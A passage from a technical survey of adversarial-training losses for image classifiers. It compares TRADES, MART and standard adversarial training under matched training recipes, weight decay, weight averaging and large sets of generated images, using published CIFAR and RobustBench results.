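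In a real network the two outputs share weights. *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) uses the chain rule to split the weight gradient of the TRADES penalty into two parts, each with the other output held fixed, and adds them. We can roughly combine the parts by assuming that an update raises the true class's logit by the same amount on both copies. The slope of the TRADES loss is then the sum of the two derivatives: −0.94 for A, −0.45 for B and −0.62 for C. All three are negative, so the update lowers the loss. For C, however, the penalty slightly offsets this benefit, contributing +0.18 to the sum, because making both outputs less wrong increases the divergence between them.

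### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose the attack on C changes nothing, so that $q$ is also (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). Every $\log(p_i/q_i)$ and every $q_i - p_i$ is then zero, so the TRADES penalty and both of its gradients are zero at any $\beta$. This leaves TRADES with the clean cross-entropy, which has a value of 1.61 and a gradient of (−0.80, 0.70, 0.10) on the clean logits. Standard training has the same value and gradient, but on the perturbed logits. MART's penalty is also zero, but its boosted cross-entropy still has a gradient of magnitude 1.27 on the true class's perturbed logit.

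The TRADES penalty vanishes when the model makes the same wrong prediction, with the same output, on the clean and perturbed images, but this is less of a problem than it seems. TRADES searches for the perturbation with the largest divergence, so if even that one leaves the output unchanged, the output is probably almost constant within the budget. Correcting the prediction on the clean image should then correct it on most perturbed copies too.

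The case is more awkward when the perturbation makes a misclassified image easier to classify, as noted with the TRADES upper bound. For C, a copy with output (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) has three times the divergence of the original attack, so the TRADES search would select it if the budget allowed. The penalty would then push down the copy's true-class logit with a strength of 1.5.

### Predictions to test

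The calculation uses three images at one moment in training, so its predictions about a whole run are tentative. They concern clean accuracy, label noise and hard examples, and existing experiments have partly tested some of them.

TRADES should lose clean accuracy as $\beta$ grows, because the penalty pushes down the true class's clean logit. The original sweep over $\beta$ fits this prediction but also fits other explanations. A more specific prediction is that blocking the penalty's gradient into the clean output should recover some of the lost accuracy. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, tested this with a related penalty on the distance between the network's internal features for the clean and perturbed images. The full penalty's gradient opposed the classification gradient for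 more than 40% of the parameters. Using only the half of the penalty that moves the clean features towards the perturbed ones produced strong conflict between the gradients, while using only the half that moves the perturbed features towards the clean ones reduced it.

Reducing the conflict between the two gradients did not reliably improve accuracy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, blocking the gradient raised their cosine similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell by half a point. Clean accuracy improved consistently, by 1.1 to 5.2 points, only when the network also had separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images. These results partly support the prediction, but the penalty differed from KL and the loss also included cross-entropy on both clean and perturbed images. Running TRADES itself with and without the blocked gradient would test the prediction more directly.

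If C's label is wrong and the network is right, standard training pushes the perturbed output towards the false label with a strength of 0.90, MART does so with a strength of 1.70, and MAIL-AT concentrates on this image. In TRADES, only the clean cross-entropy uses the label, and on C the penalty almost cancels that term's effect on the clean logit. TRADES should therefore be slower to learn wrong labels.

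*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite in an extreme test, which trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with all labels replaced by random ones. Standard adversarial training failed to converge, and changing the architecture, attack steps, optimiser or budget didn't help. TRADES with $\beta = 6$ reached nearly 100% training accuracy on both clean and perturbed images.

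The case of agreement explains how this can happen. Early in training, the gradient of the KL term was much smaller than that of the clean cross-entropy, so TRADES behaved much like ordinary training, which can memorise random labels. Clean training accuracy began to rise within the first 25 epochs, while robust accuracy did not. The KL gradient grew later and extended the memorised labels to perturbed copies of the images. Dong, Xu and colleagues also started standard training with clean cross-entropy and gradually shifted the weight to perturbed images, and the network again learned the random labels. The cancellation on C therefore applies mainly to a network that already reacts to perturbations.

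Moderate noise may be different. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that robust training, including TRADES, avoids memorising some wrong labels but lowers clean accuracy. *NoiLIn* (2021) adds wrong labels, often 40% or more, to reduce robust overfitting in both standard training and TRADES. To test the prediction, one could flip a fifth of the labels and count how many of the flipped labels a model learns under each loss at equal clean accuracy.

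For hard examples, the effort shares imply that TRADES should correct fewer of the training images that the network misclassifies midway through a run, and that MAIL-AT should let the margins of easy images shrink. Kanai and colleagues found narrow margins in networks trained with similar weights, which agrees with the second prediction. Testing the first requires tracking individual images from a shared checkpoint, because overall accuracy doesn't show which images a loss has corrected.

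Emphasizing hard images helps only if their labels suit the perturbed copies. Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that some images naturally lie close to the boundary, that their perturbed copies deserve low confidence, and that fitting one-hot labels to those copies causes robust overfitting. If so, MART, which pushes hardest on C, should overfit more than TRADES. In the original MART experiments, it overfitted less than TRADES when measured with PGD-20, but that attack overestimates MART's robustness, so the comparison needs repeating with AutoAttack at both checkpoints.

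## Comparisons with the training recipe held fixed

Researchers who propose a new loss usually also choose a training recipe, which consists of settings separate from the loss, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the training set). If the baseline used a different recipe, the comparison measures the combined effect of the loss and the recipe. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2020) lists the settings behind 21 methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256. Four methods used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

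### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with standard adversarial training at each of the three common weight decay values and changed nothing else. All figures are percentages.

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
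| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rises by nearly six points from the first row to the last, while clean accuracy barely changes, so tuning weight decay on clean images would miss the effect. With a smaller weight decay, the network learns faster at first but overfits earlier. Earlier overfitting can't fully explain the effect, because a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the best robustness when the learning rate dropped before overfitting began. Gowal and colleagues also found 0.0005 to be the best value, and removing weight decay lowered their robust accuracy by 5.06 points.

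The batch-normalisation mode used during the attack has a smaller effect, mostly on clean accuracy. A batch-normalisation layer rescales its inputs using a mean and a variance. In training mode it computes these from the current batch and updates running averages, which it uses in evaluation mode. PGD runs the network several times on each image, so in training mode every step of the attack updates the averages with intermediate adversarial images. Across six architectures, switching the attack to evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

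The original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, evaluation mode and a Gaussian starting point for the attack. Rice and colleagues, in their study of robust overfitting, used 0.0005, training mode and a uniform starting point. Pang and colleagues estimate that switching between these settings alone changes robust accuracy by about five points. Weight decay seems to account for nearly all of the difference, since raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds 4.5 points under PGD-10 and 3.5 under AutoAttack.

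Some settings also interact. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate lowered WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.6% to 50.2%. Quadrupling the learning rate as well brought it back to 55.5%.

### Where the nine-point lead of TRADES came from

The published TRADES network had 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Both were trained with a weight decay of 0.0002, but Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs without early stopping. The TRADES code lowered the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped at epoch 76, before robust overfitting could reduce robust accuracy much.

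Early stopping means measuring robust accuracy during training and keeping the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues point out that choosing this checkpoint on the test set leaks information, so they also tried choosing it on held-out training images. The accuracy curves on the two sets matched closely, which suggests that selecting on the test set, as many papers do, raises reported accuracy only a little.

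The training recipe can explain most of the nine points. In the runs by Pang and colleagues, standard adversarial training with the old weight decay reached 48.72% at its best checkpoint. With a weight decay of 0.0005 it reached 52.19%, less than a point below the published TRADES network.

But TRADES also improves with the same change. Pang and colleagues retrained it to check their recipe, and the table pairs rows from their results where the two losses used the same settings. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in percent.

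| Network | Weight decay | Normalisation in the attack | Standard | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | Training mode | 86.14 / 48.72 | 84.50 / 50.94 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | Training mode | 86.07 / 52.19 | 84.04 / 53.83 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | Evaluation mode | 87.38 / 51.93 | 85.48 / 53.80 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | Training mode | 86.73 / 49.03 | 84.50 / 51.18 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | Training mode | 86.97 / 53.26 | 85.87 / 54.22 |
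| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | Evaluation mode | 87.62 / 53.14 | 86.43 / 54.39 |

TRADES scores 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than standard training in every row under AutoAttack and 1.1 to 2.2 points lower on clean images. Mismatched settings could enlarge or reverse the AutoAttack lead. On WRN-34-10 in training mode, TRADES with the better weight decay beats standard training with the worse one by 5.1 points, but standard training leads by 1.3 points when the weight decays are swapped.

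Each cell comes from one run, so small differences mean little. Pang and colleagues also trained TRADES on WRN-34-10 with a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255 (0.0314). Although the two budgets are almost identical, AutoAttack accuracy with 0.031 was 0.8 points higher in evaluation mode and 0.3 points lower in training mode.

### Three losses in one recipe

Gowal and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the most thorough comparison of this kind. They trained more than 150 robust networks and varied the loss, the attack, the data and the other settings in separate experiments. Their default recipe was:

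- **Network.** WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters.
- **Weight updates.** 200 epochs in batches of 128, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, cut tenfold halfway through training and again at three quarters.
- **Attack during training.** PGD with 10 steps and a budget of 8/255.
- **Extra images.** In a second version, half of every batch came from 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier. The batch size was 1,024.
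- **Early stopping.** The checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out images.

For the final test they used the full suite of attacks described in the section on MART. The table gives percentages.

| Loss | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
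| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

Gowal and colleagues measured the spread only for the baseline in the first row, which they trained ten times. Its robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points without extra images and ±0.25 with them. For every other setting they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on the held-out images, which slightly favours the alternatives. The better of two random draws exceeds the mean by about 0.56 standard deviations on average, or 0.13 points here if the network chosen this way is always the more robust of the two.

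TRADES leads standard training in robust accuracy by 1.11 points without extra images and 1.04 with them. Both leads are more than four times the baseline's spread, so they are probably real, though far smaller than nine points. TRADES loses more in clean accuracy, 2.1 points without extra images and 2.6 with them. The size of the first loss is less certain, because the baseline's clean accuracy varied by ±1.20 points in that setting.

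Without extra images, MART matches TRADES in robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower. With extra images, it falls slightly behind standard training, by less than the baseline's spread. The lead of more than five points over TRADES that MART originally showed under PGD-20 therefore disappears. The recipe may slightly disadvantage MART, because it selects checkpoints using PGD-40, and PGD overestimates MART's robustness. Gowal and colleagues themselves warn that validation also needs a strong attack.

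The fixed recipe may not be neutral, because researchers developed it largely around standard adversarial training, and another loss might do better with other settings. In its favour, Gowal and colleagues reproduced a published result with it. Their TRADES network with extra images reached 59.45%, compared with 59.47% for the corresponding network from Carmon and colleagues under the same attacks.

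### The loss inside the attack

A training method uses a loss both to search for a perturbation and to update the weights. TRADES changes the loss in both steps, so its advantage could come from either change. Gowal and colleagues trained models with all six combinations of two update losses and three search losses. The margin loss in the table is the one the CW attack uses, and PGD-40 also maximizes it. Each cell gives percent accuracy without extra images, then with them.

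| Update loss | Search loss | Clean | PGD-40 | Full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85 / 90.93 | 53.87 / 61.46 | 50.80 / 58.41 |
| Standard | KL | 88.21 / 91.86 | 50.67 / 59.49 | 48.53 / 56.89 |
| Standard | Margin | 85.12 / 90.01 | 54.72 / 61.53 | 48.79 / 55.18 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 / 89.12 | 54.19 / 61.25 | 52.76 / 58.98 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 / 88.36 | 53.85 / 61.11 | 51.91 / 59.45 |
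| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 / 86.88 | 54.47 / 61.37 | 51.28 / 57.82 |

For each search loss, the TRADES update gives 0.6 to 3.4 points higher robust accuracy under the full suite than the standard update, but lower clean accuracy. The benefit of TRADES therefore comes mainly from its update. Replacing its KL search with a cross-entropy search raised robust accuracy by 0.85 points without extra images, but lowered it by 0.47 points with them. The gain may occur because a KL search ignores the label and can therefore select perturbations that correct a wrong answer.

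The same weakness may explain the results in the second row. When standard training uses perturbations from a KL search, clean accuracy rises by more than three points and robust accuracy falls by more than two, much as they would if the attacker had a smaller budget.

A margin search causes gradient masking, as discussed in the section on MART, and the masking is worse with extra images. With those images and the standard update, accuracy drops by 6.35 points between PGD-40 and the full suite after a margin search, compared with 3.05 points after a cross-entropy search. The margin search scores slightly higher than cross-entropy under PGD-40 but 3.2 points lower under the full suite. The network has learned to resist the attack it was trained on, and PGD-40 is nearly the same attack with more steps. The TRADES update roughly halves the 6.35-point drop.

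### A larger training budget

Part of TRADES's lead might come from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, which standard training could also reach, for example by using a larger perturbation budget in training than in testing. Gowal and colleagues increased the training budget by 10% and 20% and kept the test budget at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

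| Loss | Training budget | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 84.85 / 50.80 | 90.93 / 58.41 |
| Standard | 8.8/255 | 82.13 / 51.65 | 90.16 / 58.72 |
| Standard | 9.6/255 | 83.60 / 51.81 | 89.39 / 58.77 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74 / 51.91 | 88.36 / 59.45 |
| TRADES | 8.8/255 | 82.93 / 52.80 | 86.86 / 59.21 |
| TRADES | 9.6/255 | 81.85 / 52.50 | 85.79 / 58.64 |

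Without extra images, standard training with a budget of 9.6/255 comes within 0.1 points of ordinary TRADES and has higher clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues conclude that a larger budget can close the gap. They add that TRADES doesn't benefit in the same way, perhaps because it already manages the trade-off with clean accuracy.

The paper's results contradict its second claim for training without extra images. There, TRADES gains 0.89 points with a budget of 8.8/255, almost as much as standard training gains at its best budget. When the budget is tuned for both losses, TRADES leads by 1.0 point without extra images and 0.7 with them, so the gap closes only when the budget is tuned for standard training alone.

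### Weight averaging and other changes of similar size

Averaging the weights over the course of training improved robustness by at least as much as switching to TRADES. The algorithm keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1 - \tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.9975$, the average covers roughly the last 400 updates. The averaged weights are used only for testing, so training doesn't change. Averaging works with any loss and takes little extra computation. The table compares averaging with TRADES and several other changes that Gowal and colleagues made to the baseline one at a time, without extra images.

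| Change | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.85 | 50.80 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 |
| Weight averaging, $\tau = 0.9975$ | 84.91 | 52.31 |
| Batches of 512 instead of 128 | 83.31 | 51.68 |
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | 85.90 | 51.31 |
| 100 epochs instead of 200 | 84.30 | 49.89 |
| Smooth (cosine) decay of the learning rate | 83.90 | 47.49 |

Weight averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points without lowering clean accuracy. With extra images, the gain fell to 0.7 points at the best $\tau$, and the highest $\tau$ tested lowered robust accuracy. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, whereas the ordinary network peaked briefly after the second cut in the learning rate, so early stopping is less likely to miss the best checkpoint with averaging.

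Gowal and colleagues combined weight averaging with TRADES in their strongest networks, but they also changed the architecture and other settings, so it is unclear how much the gains from weight averaging and TRADES overlap. In the last row, an unsuitable learning-rate schedule lowered robust accuracy by three times as much as TRADES raised it, so differences between published results may come from the schedule rather than the loss.

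### Does early stopping make TRADES unnecessary?

Rice and colleagues suggested that standard adversarial training with early stopping is as robust as the best published methods, including TRADES. Gowal and colleagues dispute this because TRADES performed best in their experiments, even though they used early stopping for every network.

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of attack. In the runs by Rice and colleagues, standard training was about a point more robust than TRADES under PGD-10. Gowal and colleagues found the two tied under PGD-40, at 53.87% and 53.85%, and TRADES led only under the full suite of attacks. The pattern was similar for the WRN-34-10 networks of Pang and colleagues, where TRADES, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and training mode, led by 0.8 points under PGD-10 and 1.6 under AutoAttack. PGD overestimated the robustness of standard training more than that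 of TRADES, which hid a difference of about a point.

The choice of checkpoint can also reverse a ranking. Dong, Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on SVHN and ran AutoAttack on both the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy and the final one. Standard training had 46.6% accuracy at its best checkpoint and 38.2% at the end. TRADES had 40.4% and 38.9%, so it trailed by six points at the best checkpoint and led slightly at the end. This TRADES result looks suspect, however, because its PGD-10 accuracy at the best checkpoint was 59.5%, nineteen points above the AutoAttack figure. The gap resembles those in the unstable TRADES runs of Li and colleagues.

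Dong, Xu and colleagues also tried to prevent robust overfitting directly. They keep a running average $\bar p$ of the network's output on each clean training image and add a penalty for departing from it:

$$L = -\log q_y + w\,\|q - \bar p\|_2^2$$

The average keeps nine tenths of its previous value at each epoch, and $w$ rises gradually to 30. This method is called temporal ensembling and is described as a way to stop the network from memorising hard labels. It is also a divergence penalty with a slowly moving target, so it gives standard training a kind of penalty that TRADES already has.

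With this addition, AutoAttack accuracy differed by about one point between the best and final checkpoints, compared with 5.9 points for plain standard training on CIFAR-10. The next table shows AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint when both losses include the new term.

| Training with temporal ensembling | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.59 | 26.30 | 51.44 |
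| TRADES | 49.77 | 25.27 | 51.45 |

TRADES no longer has a lead. This suggests that its advantage over standard training comes largely from pulling perturbed outputs towards softer targets, which the averaged predictions provide just as well. The evidence is limited to ResNet-18.

Friendly adversarial training uses a different technique, stopping the attack early, which fared worse under a fixed recipe. When Pang and colleagues added it to standard training on ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose by three to four points and accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than one point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points.

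### Random labels and convergence

Standard adversarial training and TRADES end up within a point or two of each other on real labels, but they can be very different optimisation problems. In the random-label test in the previous section, TRADES fitted nearly the whole CIFAR-10 training set, while standard adversarial training never converged. Both methods fit almost every training image when the labels are correct. The network architecture was the same throughout, so the failure isn't due to a lack of capacity.

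Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute it to unstable gradients. Let $L(\theta)$ be the cross-entropy on a clean image and $J(\theta)$ the cross-entropy on its worst perturbed copy. Suppose that moving the image by up to $\epsilon$ changes the gradient with respect to the weights by at most $K\epsilon$. Their argument compares two settings of the weights:

1. At $\theta_1$, the gradient of $J$ is within $K\epsilon$ of the gradient of $L$.
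2. The same holds at $\theta_2$.
3. The change in the gradient of $J$ is therefore at most the change in the gradient of $L$ plus both differences:

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2K\epsilon$$

When the two settings are very close, the first term on the right is nearly zero, but the second is not. A tiny weight update can change which perturbation is worst, and the gradient then jumps.

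The inequality allows such jumps but doesn't prove that they occur, so Dong, Xu and colleagues also looked for them. They moved the weights of an untrained network a short way in a random direction. The gradient of standard adversarial training changed abruptly, while those of TRADES and ordinary training changed smoothly. During training, gradients for the same images also varied more in direction from one epoch to the next under standard adversarial training. The divergence term in TRADES also contains a maximum and could jump in the same way, but it has little influence until the network has learned the labels of the clean images.

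Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did not stop TRADES from memorising random labels. As the share of wrong labels rose, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily until the network failed to converge.

Easier convergence probably doesn't explain why TRADES is more robust on real data. If it did, an easier start should also help standard adversarial training. Pang and colleagues tested this by raising the perturbation budget gradually from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. ResNet-18 reached 48.2% to 48.5% AutoAttack accuracy with the gradual increase and 48.5% without it. Convergence matters more at large budgets, such as the 24/255 that Ding and colleagues tried.

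### A comparison from 2026

Networks and training code have changed since 2020, but a recent comparison on CIFAR-10 found similar results. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained the three main losses in one code base, ran each setting three times, and chose checkpoints by accuracy under PGD-10. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent.

| Data and network | Standard | TRADES | MART |
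|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 77.93 / 46.70 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 82.78 / 50.89 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 49.83 / 25.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 56.84 / 27.97 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.75 / 16.60 | 39.70 / 17.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79 / 20.00 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 45.57 / 21.07 |

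On CIFAR-10, TRADES has 0.9 points higher robust accuracy than standard training on both networks, close to the 1.1 points that Gowal and colleagues measured, and its clean accuracy is again two to three points lower. The robustness gain does not hold on the other two data sets, where TRADES is half a point behind on the small network and 0 to 0.4 points ahead on the large one, with reported spreads of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Its clean accuracy on these data sets is sometimes higher than that of standard training, by 3.4 points in the last row.

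MART is as robust as standard training on the small network and on CIFAR-10, and 0.7 and 1.1 points more robust on the large network with the two harder data sets. It has the lowest clean accuracy in every row, 2.2 to 6.7 points below standard training. Under PGD-10, MART is the most robust of the three losses in all six rows, so a comparison using only that attack would still rank it first.

Wang, Ye and colleagues ran these baselines to test their own method, which starts from an experiment on images near the decision boundary. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and left misclassified images unperturbed, as MMA does. Among the correctly classified images, they identified those that an attack within 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could make the model misclassify. Shrinking the perturbations of these images to 0.8/255 or to zero barely affected robustness, while small perturbations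 improved clean accuracy. Shrinking the perturbations of the other correctly classified images reduced robustness substantially.

This result is some evidence against methods such as GAIRAT, which put most of their weight on images close to the boundary. But it covers only a narrow band of margins, which may contain too few images to affect the average much. The experiment also doesn't test misclassified images, which mattered most in the experiments behind MART.

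The resulting method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), uses smaller perturbations for the images near the boundary and adds a consistency term. It makes two randomly altered versions of each training image, such as different crops, and attacks both. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two versions, $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ for their perturbed copies and $f$ for the network's output, the term compares

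$$f\big(\lambda x_1' + (1-\lambda)x_2'\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \lambda f(x_1) + (1-\lambda) f(x_2)$$

where $\lambda$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Like TRADES, it asks for agreement between clean and perturbed outputs, but on a blend of two images.

RAAT beats standard training under AutoAttack in all six settings, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, with about equal or better clean accuracy. Some of the gain may come from attacking two versions of each image, which standard training doesn't do. Cons-AT, an earlier method, is a closer comparison because it also uses two versions, and it penalizes disagreement between their perturbed outputs. RAAT beats Cons-AT by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

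*Robust Alignment* also ranks RAAT against many other published methods, but Wang, Ye and colleagues took most of those scores from earlier papers that used different training recipes. This can change a method's rank, as it does for MAIL on CIFAR-100. MAIL has the best average of the nine earlier methods in a table for ResNet-18 (60.74% clean and 22.44% AutoAttack accuracy), but the worst average of all in a table for the closely related PreActResNet-18 (46.50% and 16.70%).

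## How much the loss matters with more data and larger models

When researchers change only the loss and train on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images, TRADES, MART and standard adversarial training reach robust accuracies within about a point of each other. The most robust networks published since 2023 also train on millions of computer-generated images. The best of them in the public rankings has a robust accuracy more than 20 points higher than that of the original TRADES network.

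### The losses behind the leading networks

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for them. In April 2026, most of its leading CIFAR entries derived from one recipe. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) combined TRADES at $\beta = 5$ with up to 50 million generated images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) kept that loss and used more images. The only other loss in the table is the improved KL loss of Cui and colleagues, which revises the TRADES penalty. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

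| Data set | Network | Generated images | Loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 300 million | TRADES | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-82-8 | 300 million | TRADES | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang, Pang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 50 million | TRADES | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cui and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | Improved KL | 92.16 | 67.73 |
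| CIFAR-10 | Wang, Pang and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | TRADES | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang, Pang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 50 million | TRADES | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cui and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 50 million | Improved KL | 73.85 | 39.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang, Pang and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 50 million | TRADES | 72.58 | 38.83 |

The table leaves out entries that modify the architecture, combine several networks or alter a network after training. MeanSparse, in the last group, suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. Adding it to the top CIFAR-10 network raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered accuracy to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's AutoAttack accuracy.

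The dominance of TRADES is weaker evidence for the loss than it looks, because these papers did not choose it independently, and a reused recipe keeps its loss whether or not another would do as well. Bartoldson and colleagues reused the settings of Wang, Pang and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues reused all but the penalty. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also follows the recipe, including TRADES, and adds a term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of the image generator.

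Margin-based losses appear further down the CIFAR-10 ranking. MART is 54th with 56.29% robust accuracy and MMA is 84th with 41.44%, but both networks date from 2020 and used none of these generated images. GAIRAT's 35th place is weak evidence about reweighting, because that network used the variant that keeps the full divergence penalty on every image.

DyART, in 18th place, is a better guide to how a margin loss performs with generated data. With 10 million generated images, a WRN-28-10 reached 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. On the same architecture, TRADES reached almost the same robust accuracy (63.96%) with one million images, but its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. With 20 million images, TRADES was 3.4 points more robust than DyART but 1.3 points less accurate on clean images. We can't tell from these comparisons which loss is better, because the amount of data differs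 in both. The results do show that a margin loss can also benefit from generated images, and DyART may favour clean accuracy more than TRADES does.

### Generated training images

The generated images come from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a model trained on the CIFAR training images alone, so the classifier indirectly learns from the same photographs. To get one million images, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top-scoring fifth of each class, but for larger sets they kept every image they generated.

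The generator makes each image for a chosen class, and the cross-entropy term uses that class as the label. This recipe therefore doesn't rely on the TRADES penalty's ability to use unlabelled images.

Each epoch has 50,000 images regardless of the size of the generated set. Of these, 70% or 80% are generated and the rest are real. At 80%, training for 2,000 epochs draws from the generated set 80 million times. It would use each generated image about 80 times with a set of one million, but uses most of them only once or twice with a set of 50 million.

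Better generators helped too. Researchers measure the quality of generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images. Lower is better. Without class labels, the newer generator had an FID of 1.97, compared with 3.17 for its predecessor, although people can't tell the two sets of images apart. On CIFAR-100 with one million generated images and WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose from 32.06% with the older generator to 35.65% with the newer one, in half as many epochs. Image quality may not explain the whole gain, because the older generator's images were created without a specified class and then labeled by a classifier.

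Wang, Pang and colleagues report that the new images eliminated robust overfitting. With enough fresh images, a loss can therefore no longer look better than others by slowing overfitting. MART's original lead over TRADES came partly from this effect.

### A nearly matched pair on CIFAR-100

The two WRN-28-10 networks at the bottom of the table are the most controlled comparison of losses at this scale. Cui and colleagues used the code and configuration of Wang, Pang and colleagues and changed only the KL penalty. Their improved version spreads the weight more evenly over pairs of classes. Clean accuracy rose from 72.58% to 73.85% and AutoAttack accuracy from 38.83% to 39.18%.

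RobustBench also lists 38.77% for the TRADES network, from an additional attack called MALT. It lists no MALT result for the improved KL network, so the AutoAttack figures are the fairer comparison. On those figures, the gain is 0.35 points, or 35 of the 10,000 test images.

Each figure comes from a single network. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 five times on CIFAR-10 with one million generated images and found a spread of 0.12 points in robust accuracy and 0.15 in clean accuracy. If the spread is similar here, the difference between two single runs would vary by about 0.17 points in robust accuracy and 0.21 in clean accuracy. The robust gain is twice the expected variation and could still be partly luck. The clean gain of 1.27 points is six times the expected variation and is unlikely to be due to chance.

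In the CIFAR-10 pair, robust accuracy rises by a similarly small 0.42 points, but clean accuracy falls by 0.28 points instead of rising as it does on CIFAR-100.

Other changes on CIFAR-100 had much larger effects. The table gives gains in percentage points, with TRADES as the loss in the last two rows.

| Change | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Improved KL instead of KL, WRN-28-10, 50 million images | +1.27 | +0.35 |
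| Newer image generator, WRN-28-10, 1 million images | +5.65 | +3.59 |
| 50 million images instead of 1 million, WRN-28-10 | +4.52 | +3.18 |
| WRN-70-16 instead of WRN-28-10, 1 million images | +2.15 | +3.04 |

Only the first and last rows hold the other main settings fixed. The row for 50 million images also reflects four times as many epochs and a larger batch. Even so, each of the other changes improved robust accuracy about nine or ten times as much as changing the loss did. Changing the loss, however, adds almost no computation to training or prediction. WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10 and needs correspondingly more computation for every prediction.

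The benefit of the improved KL loss seems to shrink as data increases. On CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues gained 1.6 points of AutoAttack accuracy over KL without generated images, but 0.35 points with 50 million of them. The architecture and other training methods also differed, so the extra data may not be the only reason. SOVR's lead over cross-entropy was 1.2 points without generated images and 1.6 points with a million, though on a different network. So more data doesn't remove every difference between losses, at least up to a million generated images.

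### TRADES in a vision transformer

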